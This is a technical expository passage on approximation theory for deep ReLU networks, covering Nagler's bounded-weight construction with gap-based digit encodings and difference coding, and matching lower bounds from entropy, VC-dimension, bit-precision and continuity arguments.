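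Comparing $\theta$ with 1/2 requires a steep slope, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 there and a ReLU network is continuous. With $m$ stored digits, $\theta$ can equal $1/2 - 2^{-m}$ or $1/2$, which have different first digits. The network's output must rise from 0 to 1 between these two inputs, so its slope must reach at least $2^m$, which is more than $10^{30}$ for 100 digits.

Nagler instead uses an encoding from work by Ou and colleagues (2024), which writes the same zeros and ones in base 3:

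$$\theta = \sum_{k} b_k\,3^{-k}, \qquad b_k \in \{0, 1\} .$$

If the first digit is 0, the others add up to at most $1/9 + 1/27 + \dots = 1/6$. If it is 1, then $\theta$ is at least 1/3. No valid input lies between 1/6 and 1/3, however long the string is, and the ramp can use this gap:

$$b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(6\theta - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(6\theta - 2) .$$

The right side is 0 up to 1/6, then rises with slope 6 to 1 at 1/3 and stays there. The remainder is now $3\theta - b_1$.

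As an example, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes $1/3 + 0 + 1/27 + 1/81 = 31/81$. The network reads it in four steps:

| Step | $\theta$ | $6\theta$ | Digit from the ramp | Remainder $3\theta - b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31/81 | 2.30 | 1.30 − 0.30 = 1 | 4/27 |
| 2 | 4/27 | 0.89 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 2.67 | 1.67 − 0.67 = 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2.00 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |

In binary the same string would be 11/16, and the ramp would need a slope of 16 to separate 7/16 from 8/16. The base-3 ramp would still have slope 6 after a thousand digits. (The stored number itself must be correct to its last digit in either base, a requirement that the next section takes up.)

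The gap comes from leaving the digit 2 unused, not from base 3 itself. Yarotsky's 2018 code also uses base 3, but it uses all three digits, for "down", "same" and "up". This leaves no gap of fixed size, so a string of 100 symbols requires slopes above $3^{100}$, or about $10^{47}$. Nagler's general version works in any base $\zeta \ge 3$ with the digits 0 to $\zeta - 2$, so a three-symbol alphabet can be written in base 4.

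A wide layer can also read several digits at once. With four base-3 digits, the possible inputs fall into $2^4 = 16$ separate clusters, and a piecewise linear function with at most 32 kinks returns all four digits and the remainder. The number of clusters grows exponentially with the number of digits read in one step, so a layer of width about $N$ can read about $\log N$ digits. $L$ layers can then read about $L \log N$ digits, with slopes that stay of order $N$.

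The network must also store the encoded numbers. It computes the index of the block that contains the input and feeds this index to a piecewise linear function that passes through the right number at each index. One hidden layer would need a unit for every block, but two layers need far fewer. Suppose $N^2$ indices are split into $N$ groups of $N$. The first layer places kinks only near the ends of the groups, which takes at most $3N$ units. Each unit of the second layer receives a function that crosses zero once in every group, and the ReLU turns each crossing into a new kink. One unit thus creates up to $N$ kinks, so about $N$ units create the $N^2$ that the function needs. Repeating this $L$ times in sequence stores $N^2L$ numbers.

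A network of width about $N$ and depth about $L$ can therefore store and read

$$\underbrace{N^2L}_{\text{numbers}} \times \underbrace{L\log N}_{\text{digits in each}} = N^2L^2\log N \ \text{ digits.}$$

The network has about $N^2L$ weights, so this comes to about $L \log N$ digits per weight. Each additional layer adds weights and also increases the number of digits that every other weight can usefully store.

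The number of digits a ReLU network can read from a weight depends on its depth because it reads them in sequence. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk demonstrate this with networks that use a periodic function, such as the sine, alongside ReLU. These networks can look up a digit by repeated halving instead of passing every earlier digit. Their error falls as fast as $\exp(-c\sqrt{W})$ for some $c > 0$, and a single weight stores all the information about the target. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk call the result purely theoretical and do not expect anyone to build such a network with practical technology.

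### Finding the cell that contains the input

Before decoding, the network must identify the cell containing $x$. For each coordinate it uses a staircase with $K$ steps, whose value on the interval from $k/K$ to $(k+1)/K$ is $k/K$. Because the staircase is continuous, it rises to the next step over a thin strip of width $\delta$ just before each cell boundary. Across all $d$ coordinates, the cube contains $d(K-1)$ such strips, and the staircases are correct everywhere outside them.

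In one dimension, the staircase has about $N^2L^2\log N$ steps, but the storage scheme above handles only $N^2L$. Nagler, following Shen and colleagues, therefore uses two staircases in succession. For 10,000 steps, the first finds which of 100 coarse intervals contains the input, and the second finds which of the 100 steps inside that interval contains it.

Inside a strip, the output can be badly wrong. The staircase returns a value between two grid points, so the block index may fall between two whole numbers. The piecewise linear function that stores the encoded numbers then returns a value between two of them, and the digits of that value are meaningless. We can still keep the average error small by clipping the output and making the strips very thin. For $d = 2$, $K = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the strips cover about 0.02% of the square. This does not control the sup-norm error, because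 a single bad input can make it large.

The repair is to evaluate the network at several slightly shifted inputs and take the median. Nagler uses the $2d + 1$ points

$$x + i\delta\,(1, 1, \dots, 1), \qquad i = -d, \dots, d,$$

clipped to the cube where necessary. In any one coordinate, these points are $\delta$ apart. If $(2d+1)\delta \le 1/K$, they span less than the distance between neighbouring strips, and a strip of width $\delta$ contains at most one of them. Each coordinate can thus spoil at most one point, so at most $d$ of the $2d+1$ points are bad and at least $d + 1$ are good. The bad values are too few to fill either the upper or the lower half of the sorted list, so the median always lies between two good values.

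For $d = 2$, suppose $f(x) = 0.70$ and the five evaluations return 0.70, −3.1, 0.71, 8.4 and 0.70. The median is 0.70, even though two of the five values are far off. Evaluating at shifted points instead of at $x$ adds an error of at most the change in $f$ over a distance of $d\delta$, which is negligible when $\delta$ is small.

A ReLU network can compute the median exactly. The median of $2d+1$ numbers is the sum of the $d+1$ largest minus the sum of the $d$ largest, and for any $k$ the sum of the $k$ largest equals

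$$\min_i \Big( k\,y_i + \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(y_j - y_i) \Big) .$$

For the five values above and $k = 3$, the minimum occurs at $y_i = 0.70$ and equals $2.10 + 0.01 + 7.70 = 9.81$, which matches $8.4 + 0.71 + 0.70$.

Lu and colleagues had previously used medians to smooth one coordinate at a time, with three copies for each coordinate, so their network is $3^d$ times as wide as the original. Nagler's diagonal shifts need only $2d + 1$ copies. Siegel (2023) and Hong and Kratsios (2024) had already reduced the number of copies to order $d$ by using several different grids.

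### One digit per coefficient

If each Taylor coefficient takes a bounded number of digits, the network can use $K^d \approx N^2L^2\log N$ cells, and the error $K^{-s}$ is of order $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/d}$. The obvious encoding, which stores each coefficient by itself to an accuracy of $K^{-s}$, takes on the order of $\log K$ digits per coefficient. Lu and colleagues use this encoding, and their network needs a width of order $N\log N$ and a depth of order $L\log L$ to reach an error of $(NL)^{-2s/d}$.

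For $s \le 1$, the up-down-same code used for the 10,000 cells avoids this problem, because neighbouring values differ by no more than the required accuracy. The code fails for $s > 1$ because neighbouring values can differ by more than that. When $s = 2$, for example, the values must be accurate to $K^{-2}$, but neighbouring values can differ by $K^{-1}$, which is $K$ rounding steps.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk solved this for very deep networks by predicting each coefficient from its neighbours. At each grid point, their decoder uses the Taylor coefficients it already has to predict those at the next point. The prediction for a derivative of order $j$ is off by less than four rounding steps of size $K^{j-s}$. A correction between −3 and 3 steps brings it within one step, and one base-7 digit per coefficient can store that correction. They use all seven digits, so there is no gap and the slopes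 again grow exponentially. Their decoder also processes the grid points one after another, so it does not use a wide layer's ability to read $\log N$ digits at once.

Nagler's construction also takes one digit per coefficient, but it stores higher-order differences and works for any width and depth with bounded weights. The first difference of a sequence is $\Delta a_i = a_{i+1} - a_i$, the second is $\Delta^2 a_i = \Delta a_{i+1} - \Delta a_i$, and so on. The values of a smooth function at equally spaced points have small higher differences because the function's higher derivatives are bounded.

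The sine function on the unit interval with $s = 2$ and $K = 10$ is a convenient example. The rounding step is $K^{-2} = 1/100$. Dividing $\sin(0), \sin(0.1), \dots, \sin(1)$ by this step and rounding down gives the first row:

| | |
|---|---|
| Values $a_i$ | 0, 9, 19, 29, 38, 47, 56, 64, 71, 78, 84 |
| First differences | 9, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6 |
| Second differences | 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, −1 |

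On a finer grid, the values and the first differences get larger: for $K = 100$ they reach 8,414 and about 100. The second differences do not grow. Before rounding, they are at most one step in absolute value, and rounding changes them by less than two, so they always lie between −2 and 2. Five symbols fit into one digit in base 6 with one digit left unused. (Nagler's general bound for $s = 2$ is more generous and uses base 34.)

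The network recovers the values from the first value, the first difference and the stored digits $d_\ell = \Delta^2 a_\ell$:

$$a_i = a_1 + (i-1)\,\Delta a_1 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{i-2} (i - \ell - 1)\, d_\ell .$$

This is the Taylor–Newton identity, the discrete counterpart of Taylor's formula with remainder. For the fifth value it gives $0 + 4 \cdot 9 + 3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 38$. The network then outputs 0.38, which is within the required 1/100 of $\sin(0.4) \approx 0.389$. For general $s$, the stored differences have order $h$, the smallest whole number that is at least $s$, and the multipliers are binomial coefficients.

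These multipliers grow with the length of the string. A block has about $L\log N$ positions, so evaluating the formula in one step would require weights of order $(L \log N)^{h-1}$. To avoid this, Nagler cuts each block into $L$ segments of about $\log N$ positions. At the start of a segment, the network holds the current value and its differences up to order $h - 1$. It reads the segment's digits in one layer, computes the segment's values, and computes the starting value and differences for the next segment. In the sine example, a segment that starts at the fourth value needs only $a_4 = 29$ and $\Delta a_4 = 9$ to continue with the digits $0, 0, -1, \dots$ Within a segment, the multipliers are at most of order $(\log N)^{h-1}$ and do not depend on the depth.

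The other Taylor coefficients need less accuracy. The polynomial multiplies a derivative of order $j$ by $j$ factors of size at most $1/K$, so an error of $K^{-(s-j)}$ in the derivative changes the polynomial by at most the order of the Taylor remainder, $K^{-s}$. The derivative has smoothness $s - j$, so differences of order $h - j$ suffice. In the example, the slopes of the sine function need an accuracy of only 1/10, and first differences are enough.

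In two or more dimensions, the grid points must first be arranged in a single sequence, and the obvious ways of doing this do not keep the differences small. Going row by row produces a jump between the end of one row and the start of the next. Nagler shows with an example that no other order works when $s > 1$. For $f(x) = x_1$, the values on the grid are multiples of $1/K$, and so are the second differences of any sequence made of them. On a fine grid, the second differences would have to be smaller than $1/K$, and therefore zero, so the sequence would be constant or change by the same amount at every step. But $x_1$ takes each of its $K$ values $K^{d-1}$ times, which no such sequence can do.

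So Nagler leaves a gap of $K$ positions after each row and fills it with made-up values. They come from Hermite interpolation, which fits a polynomial that matches the function and its derivatives at the end of one row and the start of the next. For $d = 2$ and $K = 10$, the sequence grows from 100 positions to about 190. The made-up values correspond to no input and serve only to keep the differences small. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk did not need these extra values because their decoder tracks all the partial derivatives together, so it can change direction and keep predicting.

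### The theorem and its predecessors

With these parts in place, Nagler proves the following. For every $s > 0$ and every $d \ge 1$, there are constants $A$ and $C$, depending only on $s$ and $d$, such that for all $N \ge 2$ and $L \ge 1$

$$\sup_{f}\ \inf_{\phi}\ \|f - \phi\|_\infty \;\le\; C\,(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/d} .$$

Here $f$ ranges over the Hölder class of smoothness $s$ with constant 1, and $\phi$ over the fully connected ReLU networks of width $AN$ and depth $AL$ whose weights and biases are at most 1 in absolute value. The width and depth can be chosen independently. Up to constants, no network of this size with bounded weights can do better (see the next section).

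The proof adds three errors outside the strips. The Taylor remainder and the error from rounding the coefficients are both of order $K^{-s}$. The monomial networks of the previous section contribute $N^{-cL}$, which is smaller than $K^{-s}$ if the constant $c$ is large enough. Taking the median then extends the bound to the whole cube.

At this stage the weights can still be of order $N$. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every $c > 0$, one can scale down every layer and then multiply the output by about $N^{L}$ to compensate. This multiplication takes roughly $L$ more layers, each adding up about $N$ copies of its input, as in Schmidt-Hieber's network.

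Several other results came between Yarotsky's 2018 theorem and this one. In *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, Yang (2024) reached the error $(NL)^{-2s/d}$ for every $s$ without the additional logarithms in width and depth. Yang's theorem also covers functions whose derivatives are bounded only on average. Nagler reports two more results from 2026. Nagler and Langer kept the weights to order $N$ but needed some additional depth, and Ou and Bölcskei obtained the best possible rate with bounded weights for Lipschitz functions of one variable. The table omits constant factors, and "fixed" means that the width does not grow with the depth.

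| Result | Smoothness | Width | Depth | Size of weights | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarotsky, 2018 | $s \le 1$ | fixed | $L$ | not tracked | $L^{-2s/d}$ |
| Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019 | every $s$ | fixed | $L$ | not tracked | $(L/\log L)^{-2s/d}$ |
| Lu and colleagues, 2020 | whole numbers | $N\log N$ | $L\log L$ | not tracked | $(NL)^{-2s/d}$ |
| Shen and colleagues, 2021 | $s \le 1$ | $N$ | $L$ | exponential in $L$ | $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/d}$ |
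| Yang, 2024 | every $s$ | $N$ | $L$ | at least exponential in $L$ | $(NL)^{-2s/d}$ |
| Nagler and Langer, 2026 | every $s$ | $N$ | $L + L\sqrt{\log L/\log N}$ | $N$ | $(NL)^{-2s/d}$ |
| Ou and Bölcskei, 2026 | $s = d = 1$ | $N$ | $L$ | bounded | $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-1}$ |
| Nagler, October 2026 | every $s$ | $N$ | $L$ | bounded | $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/d}$ |

The entry for Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk is for their fully connected networks of width $2d + 10$, which work for every smoothness $s$. These networks decode each coefficient from scratch, which adds a logarithmic factor to the error bound. A more complicated architecture that depends on $s$ achieves $W^{-2s/d}$ without this factor.

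The error column has improved since 2020 by a factor of $(\log N)^{s/d}$. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $s = d$ this factor is about 7, and the constants in these theorems could hide a larger difference. The weights column has changed more. Shen and colleagues already had the right error for $s \le 1$, but with weights that grow exponentially with depth. Such weights make the class of networks much richer than necessary, which matters when the network has to be chosen from noisy data.

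### One formula for wide and deep networks

Since $W \approx N^2L$, the product $N^2L^2\log N$ is about $W L \log N$, and the bound becomes

$$(W L\log N)^{-s/d} .$$

If the depth is fixed, $N$ is of order $\sqrt{W}$ and $\log N$ is about half of $\log W$. The error is then of order $(W\log W)^{-s/d}$, slightly better than the $W^{-s/d}$ of local Taylor polynomials. If the width is fixed, $L$ is proportional to $W$ and the error is of order $W^{-2s/d}$. When the depth grows like $W^{a}$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1, the exponent is $(1 + a)s/d$, which agrees with the depth Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk give for exponents between $s/d$ and $2s/d$.

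Suppose that $s/d = 1/2$ and the budget is a million weights. Without the constants, the formula gives these errors for three shapes of network:

| $N$ | $L$ | $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00038 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.000047 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0000066 |

The deepest network's bound is 58 times smaller than the widest one's, with the same number of weights. (The actual width and depth are larger by the factor $A$, so $L = 1$ stands for a fixed number of hidden layers and not for a single one.)

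For this reason, Lu and colleagues argue that approximation bounds should be stated in terms of width and depth. People who build a network choose these two numbers, and networks with the same $W$ can have very different guarantees. A bound in terms of width and depth also implies one in terms of $W$, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Before Nagler's theorem, Shen and colleagues had already gained a logarithmic factor at fixed depth for Lipschitz functions of one variable, obtaining an error of order $1/(W\log W)$ with 31 hidden layers. This matches the rate of Yarotsky's four-layer networks from the previous section, but with an architecture fixed in advance. For $s > 1$, Nagler's theorem is the first to reach $(W\log W)^{-s/d}$ at fixed depth.

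## Why no ReLU network of the same size can do better

If the weights stay bounded, no construction can improve on Nagler's error of order $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/d}$ by more than a constant factor. The proof compares the number of clearly different functions in a Hölder class with the number that networks of a given size can produce. For weights of any size, counting sign patterns gives almost the same limit. The limit is much stricter if every weight has a fixed number of bits, or if the weights must vary continuously with the target. In either case, the error cannot fall faster than $W^{-s/d}$.

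### Bumps with arbitrary signs

One hard family of functions is enough for all of these arguments. We divide the cube into $K^d$ equal cells and in each cell put a smooth bump that is zero outside the cell. Squeezing a bump into a cell of side $1/K$ multiplies its Hölder constant by $K^s$, so the bump stays in the class only if its height is at most $cK^{-s}$, where $c$ depends on $s$ and $d$. We give every bump this maximum height and choose each sign freely, which gives $2^{K^d}$ functions in the class.

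For Lipschitz functions of one variable with slope at most 1, the bumps can be tents. With $K = 100$, each tent is 1/200 high, and choosing the sign of each tent gives $2^{100}$ functions. Any two have opposite signs in at least one cell, so they differ by 1/100 at its centre.

### Bounded weights: counting functions

The metric entropy of a class at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that cover the class. In base 2, it is the number of bits needed to specify a member to within $\varepsilon$. In the tent example, a ball of radius below 1/200 in the sup norm contains at most one of the $2^{100}$ functions, so the entropy is at least 100 bits. In general, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ just below $cK^{-s}$ takes at least $K^d$ bits, which is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. A constant multiple of this many bits is also enough, because the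 encoding in the previous section stores a bounded number of digits per cell.

Suppose that every function in the Hölder class lies within $\varepsilon$ of some network of width $N$ and depth $L$, and that $M$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover these networks. Each function in the class is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the centre of one of the balls, so $M$ balls of radius $2\varepsilon$ cover the class. (Nagler uses $3\varepsilon$ to allow for functions with no best approximating network.) Since the entropy of the Hölder class at accuracy $2\varepsilon$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$, the entropy of the networks at accuracy $\varepsilon$ must be at least of that order.

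Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, calculate how large the entropy of the networks is. Let $B \ge 1$ be the cap on the absolute value of weights and biases. If every weight changes by at most $\eta$, the output changes by at most

$$L\,(N+1)^L B^{L-1}\,\eta$$

anywhere on the cube, because each layer can multiply an existing error by about $NB$. To keep the output within $\varepsilon$, it is enough to store each weight to about $L\log(NB) + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ binary digits. For $N = 100$, $L = 10$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this comes to 80 digits after the binary point. Multiplying the digits per weight by the number of weights gives an entropy of at most order

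$$N^2L\,\big(L\log(NB) + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

For bounded weights, the comparison with the Hölder class becomes

$$\varepsilon^{-d/s} \;\le\; C\,\big(N^2L^2\log N + N^2L\log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

The second term does not change the result. When it is larger, $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ is at most of order $N^2L\log(N^2L)$, which is never of higher order than $N^2L^2\log N$. The error is therefore at least a constant times $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/d}$ for every $s$ and $d$. This matches Nagler's upper bound, so the rate is exact. The rate stays the same if the weight bound $B$ grows like a fixed power of $N$, since $\log(NB)$ is then still of order $\log N$.

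Ou and Bölcskei also prove that their estimate of the entropy is sharp up to a constant factor once $N$ and $L$ are at least 60. In their proof, the networks produce all continuous piecewise linear functions with about $N^2L$ equally spaced breakpoints and heights that can grow exponentially with $L$. Therefore, no family of networks whose number of weights is of lower order can contain all networks of width $N$ and depth $L$. Nagler's theorem shows that networks also use their capacity well. Up to a constant factor, no class of networks, splines or any other functions can reach the same accuracy with a smaller entropy. The sharp estimate alone does not show this, because the very tall functions in its proof are useless for approximating a target between −1 and 1.

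The argument weakens as the weights grow. According to Nagler, the exponentially large weights in Yang's construction raise the entropy to order $N^2L^3\log N$, and the lower bound on the error falls accordingly. Without a cap on the weights, the entropy is infinite, even for networks whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Two units can form a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width $w$, with slope $1/w$. Infinitely many ramps fit side by side in the unit interval if their widths shrink quickly enough, and any two of them differ by 1 at some point.

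### Arbitrary weights: counting signs

Large weights can make a network arbitrarily steep, but a network of fixed size can produce every combination of signs only on a limited number of points. A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of plus and minus signs to the points, some function in the class has those signs there. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

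Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers is at most of order $WL\log W$. As the weights vary, the network's output at each of $m$ fixed inputs is a polynomial in the weights, of degree at most $L$, as long as no unit switches on or off at any of these inputs. A 1968 theorem by Warren limits how many sign patterns a collection of polynomials can have. Applying it layer by layer gives at most $(4emL)^{WL}$ sign patterns at the $m$ inputs. Shattering the inputs requires all $2^m$ sign patterns, so $m$ is at most $WL\log_2(4emL)$, and therefore at most of order $WL\log W$.

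In the more detailed version of this count, a weight near the input contributes to the exponent up to $L$ times, while a weight in the last layer contributes once. The networks that come close to the limit keep most of their weights near the input. They shatter $nm$ points by storing $m$ signs in each of $n$ weights and reading them with bit extraction, a technique originally developed for this purpose. By the formula of Bartlett and colleagues, a network with $n = 3{,}200$ and $m = 100$ has 6,402 parameters and shatters 320,000 points.

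The bumps turn a limit on signs into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that the networks can approximate every signed bump function with an error below the height of the bumps. At the centre of each cell, the network then has the same sign as the bump. Since the signs were arbitrary, the networks shatter the $K^d$ centres, and $K^d$ cannot exceed their VC dimension. So if $K^d$ is just above the VC dimension, at least one of the bump functions has an error of at least $cK^{-s}$. With $W \approx N^2L$, this gives

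$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; c\,\big(N^2L^2\log(NL)\big)^{-s/d}$$

for networks with weights of any size. Shen and colleagues work the argument out for $s \le 1$, and Siegel (2022), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, does so for every $s > 0$.

On a slightly finer grid, almost all of the bump functions are hard to approximate. Suppose there are 100 cells and the class of networks has a VC dimension of at most 10. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, these networks can produce fewer than $2^{50}$ of the $2^{100}$ sign patterns. If we choose each cell's sign by a coin toss, the probability that any network in the class matches all of them is below $2^{-50}$, even if we select the network after seeing the signs.

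Siegel uses this surplus of patterns to extend the lower bound to average errors. There is a pattern that disagrees with every network of this size in at least a tenth of the cells. The same holds on every shifted copy of the grid, because shifting a network's input gives another network of the same size. The error is therefore of order $K^{-s}$ on a substantial part of the cube, and the root mean squared error for uniformly distributed inputs has the same lower bound as the sup norm error. In *A general approximation lower bound in Lp norm*, Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022) prove the same bound up to logarithmic factors by a different method, answering a question posed by DeVore, Hanin and Petrova. For regression, measuring the average error instead of the largest therefore does not make the worst functions in a Hölder class easier to approximate.

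### The remaining gap for unbounded weights

The sign argument gives $\log(NL)$ where Nagler's upper bound has $\log N$. The two logarithms are of the same order if the depth is at most a fixed power of the width. If the width is fixed, another bound by Bartlett and colleagues, of order $N^3L^2$, closes the gap. The gap remains for networks whose width grows, but so slowly that $\log L$ is much larger than $\log N$, for example with $L = 2^N$. According to Nagler, it is still open whether very large weights can improve the rate for these networks.

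Any improvement would be small at ordinary network sizes. For $N = 100$ and $L = 10{,}000$, $\log(NL)$ is three times $\log N$, so the two bounds differ by a factor of $3^{s/d}$, up to constants. Bartlett and colleagues describe the regime as very narrow and expect practical networks to lie outside it.

They also show why bit extraction cannot produce a larger VC dimension there. If a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers computes the last binary digit of every whole number below $2^m$, then $m$ is at most of order $L\log(W/L)$, or about $L\log N$. So a network cannot read more digits from a weight than Nagler's decoder does. If someone could lower the upper bound on the VC dimension to order $N^2L^2\log N$, Nagler's rate would be optimal for weights of any size.

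### Weights with a fixed number of bits

So far, a weight could be any real number, but a computer stores it with some number $b$ of bits. A network architecture with $W$ weights can then produce at most $2^{Wb}$ different functions. If every function in the Hölder class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of these, they are the centres of a cover, and the entropy of the class gives

$$Wb \ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge c'\,(Wb)^{-s/d} .$$

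This count involves neither the depth nor the size of the weights, and it applies to any activation function.

With 32-bit numbers, $b$ is a constant, so the error cannot fall faster than $W^{-s/d}$, however deep the network is. The doubled exponent $2s/d$ requires the bits per weight to grow in proportion to $W$. A 32-bit weight can hold the up-down-same symbols of at most 20 cells, which improves the error by a constant factor but leaves the exponent unchanged. Siegel concludes that any numerical implementation of the faster rate is inherently unstable.

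Cleverer rounding does not help much either. Ou and Bölcskei show that if networks with weights from a finite set are to approximate every network of the same width and depth to within $\kappa$, each weight needs at least on the order of $L\log(NB) + \log(1/\kappa)$ bits. This holds even if one chooses all the rounded weights jointly. Rounding each weight separately to an evenly spaced grid already achieves this order.

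*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) studies how the best possible error changes as the number of bits increases. The networks approximate Lipschitz functions of one variable, and their weights are bounded numbers with $b$ binary places.

With very few bits, the error falls exponentially in $b$. Precision alone can limit the approximation, even for a constant function. At $x = 0$, the output of a network with $L$ hidden layers is an integer multiple of $2^{-(L+1)b}$, because each layer adds at most $b$ binary places. If the constant lies halfway between two such multiples, the error there is at least half a step. With $b = 2$ and a single hidden layer, the step is 1/16, so the error is at least 1/32 however wide the network is.

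Once the weights have enough bits, the error falls in proportion to $1/(N^2Lb)$. In this range the network is memory-optimal, meaning that its total number of bits is within a constant factor of the minimum that any method needs for the same accuracy. When $b$ reaches about $L\log N$, the error levels off at order $1/(N^2L^2\log N)$. A deeper network can therefore use more bits in each weight.

Ou and colleagues also show how to convert a network with high-precision weights into a deeper one that computes the same function with low-precision weights and is still memory-optimal. They compare this to audio converters that take many coarse samples instead of a few fine ones. The conversion does not preserve the doubled exponent. A very deep network with $W$ weights of about $W$ bits each stores about $W^2$ bits, so an equivalent network with short weights needs about $W^2$ weights. Relative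 to its own number of weights, the new network has exponent $s/d$ again.

### Weights that vary continuously with the target

The fourth argument allows unlimited precision but requires the weights to depend continuously on $f$, meaning that a small enough change in $f$ changes the weights by as little as we like. If a rule assigns $W$ weights to each function in the Hölder class in this way, the error cannot fall faster than $W^{-s/d}$. This is the 1989 theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli from the previous section, as Achour and colleagues summarize it. The theorem holds however the weights produce a function, so it covers networks with any activation and other methods with $W$ parameters.

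The case of one weight shows the main idea. The functions to approximate have two bumps, with heights $u$ and $v$, where the larger of $|u|$ and $|v|$ equals the maximum height $h$. The pairs $(u, v)$ form a closed loop around the origin, with $-f$ opposite each function $f$. A continuous rule assigns a weight $a(f)$ to each function. Moving halfway around the loop, from some $f$ to $-f$, changes the difference $a(f) - a(-f)$ continuously and reverses its sign, so the difference must be zero somewhere on the way. At that point $f$ and $-f$ have the same weight, so the rule returns the same approximation for both. Since $f$ and $-f$ are $2h$ apart, the error is at least $h$ for at least one of them.

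With $W$ weights, the same argument uses $W + 1$ bumps and a $W$-dimensional sphere in place of the loop. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology guarantees that a continuous map from this sphere to lists of $W$ numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. The bumps fit on a grid with $K^d$ of order $W$, so their height $h$ is of order $W^{-s/d}$.

Suppose a rule stores each Lipschitz function of one variable in 200 weights that vary continuously with the function. The rule then approximates some combination of 201 tents of height 1/402 with an error of at least 1/402. Interpolating between 200 values has an error of up to about 1/400, so it is almost as good as a continuous rule can be. Only weights that depend on the target count toward the 200, so adding a fixed decoder does not change this limit. The packed weights of the previous section get below it because they jump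 as the target changes.

The limit for weights of finite precision and the limit for weights that vary continuously with $f$ have the same exponent, but neither implies the other. Weights with finitely many possible values cannot vary continuously with $f$ unless they are constant, so the two limits otherwise cover different ways of choosing the weights.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk arrange the possible exponents $p$ in a phase diagram. To reach error $W^{-p}$, the networks need a VC dimension of at least order $W^{pd/s}$. Since the VC dimension is at most of order $WL\log W$, the depth $L$ must be at least $W^{pd/s-1}$ up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the depth of their constructions. The bit count gives the same power of $W$ for the precision of each weight. The table omits logarithmic factors.

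| Error | Minimum depth | Minimum bits per weight | Continuous choice of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W^{-s/d}$ | fixed | fixed | possible |
| $W^{-1.5\,s/d}$ | $\sqrt{W}$ | $\sqrt{W}$ | impossible |
| $W^{-2s/d}$ | $W$ | $W$ | impossible |

No ReLU network reaches an exponent above $2s/d$, because the VC dimension is at most of order $W^2$ at any depth.

### Continuity and gradient training

Gradient descent is a rule that assigns weights to a target function $f$. This rule is continuous if the activation function is smooth, the labels are exact values of $f$, and the initial weights, step sizes and order of the data are fixed in advance. Each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, which depends continuously on the current weights and the labels. After a finite number of steps, the final weights therefore depend continuously on the labels, which in turn depend continuously on $f$.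 The 1989 theorem then implies that, for some function in the Hölder class, the trained network has a uniform error of at least order $W^{-s/d}$, however many samples and steps the training uses.

If the initial weights are random, there is such a function for each draw, but it may differ between draws. Continuity can fail if the training procedure stops or changes its step size when the loss crosses a threshold. It can also fail when the number of steps goes to infinity, because a limit of continuous maps need not be continuous.

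The theorem does not strictly apply to ReLU, because the slope of $\max(x, 0)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The first training step from fixed initial weights is still continuous in the labels, since the gradient there depends linearly on them. But after that step, a unit's input at some data point can be just above zero for one set of labels and just below zero for an almost identical set. The next updates can then differ by an amount that does not shrink as the two sets of labels get closer. The trained weights can therefore jump in response to a tiny change in the labels, and the theorem does not rule out an exponent above $s/d$. However, bit extraction requires jumps that rewrite the digits of a weight according to a code, and there is no evident reason why units switching on and off during training would produce such jumps.

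## What the input dimension costs, and which assumptions reduce the cost

All of these bounds depend on the ratio $s/d$, so they are weak for functions of many variables. For $s = 2$, the rate $W^{-s/d}$ is $W^{-1}$ with two inputs and $W^{-1/5}$ with ten. The constants in front of the rates also depend on the dimension, and at realistic network sizes they can matter more than the exponent. Under some assumptions about the target function or the inputs, $d$ can be replaced in the exponent by a much smaller number.

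### Ten inputs and an error of 0.01

Let $s = 2$, $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and set all constants to 1. The Taylor error on a grid with $K$ cells per side is $K^{-2}$, so reaching $\varepsilon$ takes $K = 10$, or $10^{10}$ cells in total. A network of fixed depth needs about one weight per cell, or $10^{10}$ weights. A network of fixed width with $W$ weights has an error of $W^{-2s/d} = W^{-0.4}$, so $10^5$ weights are enough. But it needs about $10^5$ layers, and by the bit count in the previous section, each weight needs about $10^5$ bits.

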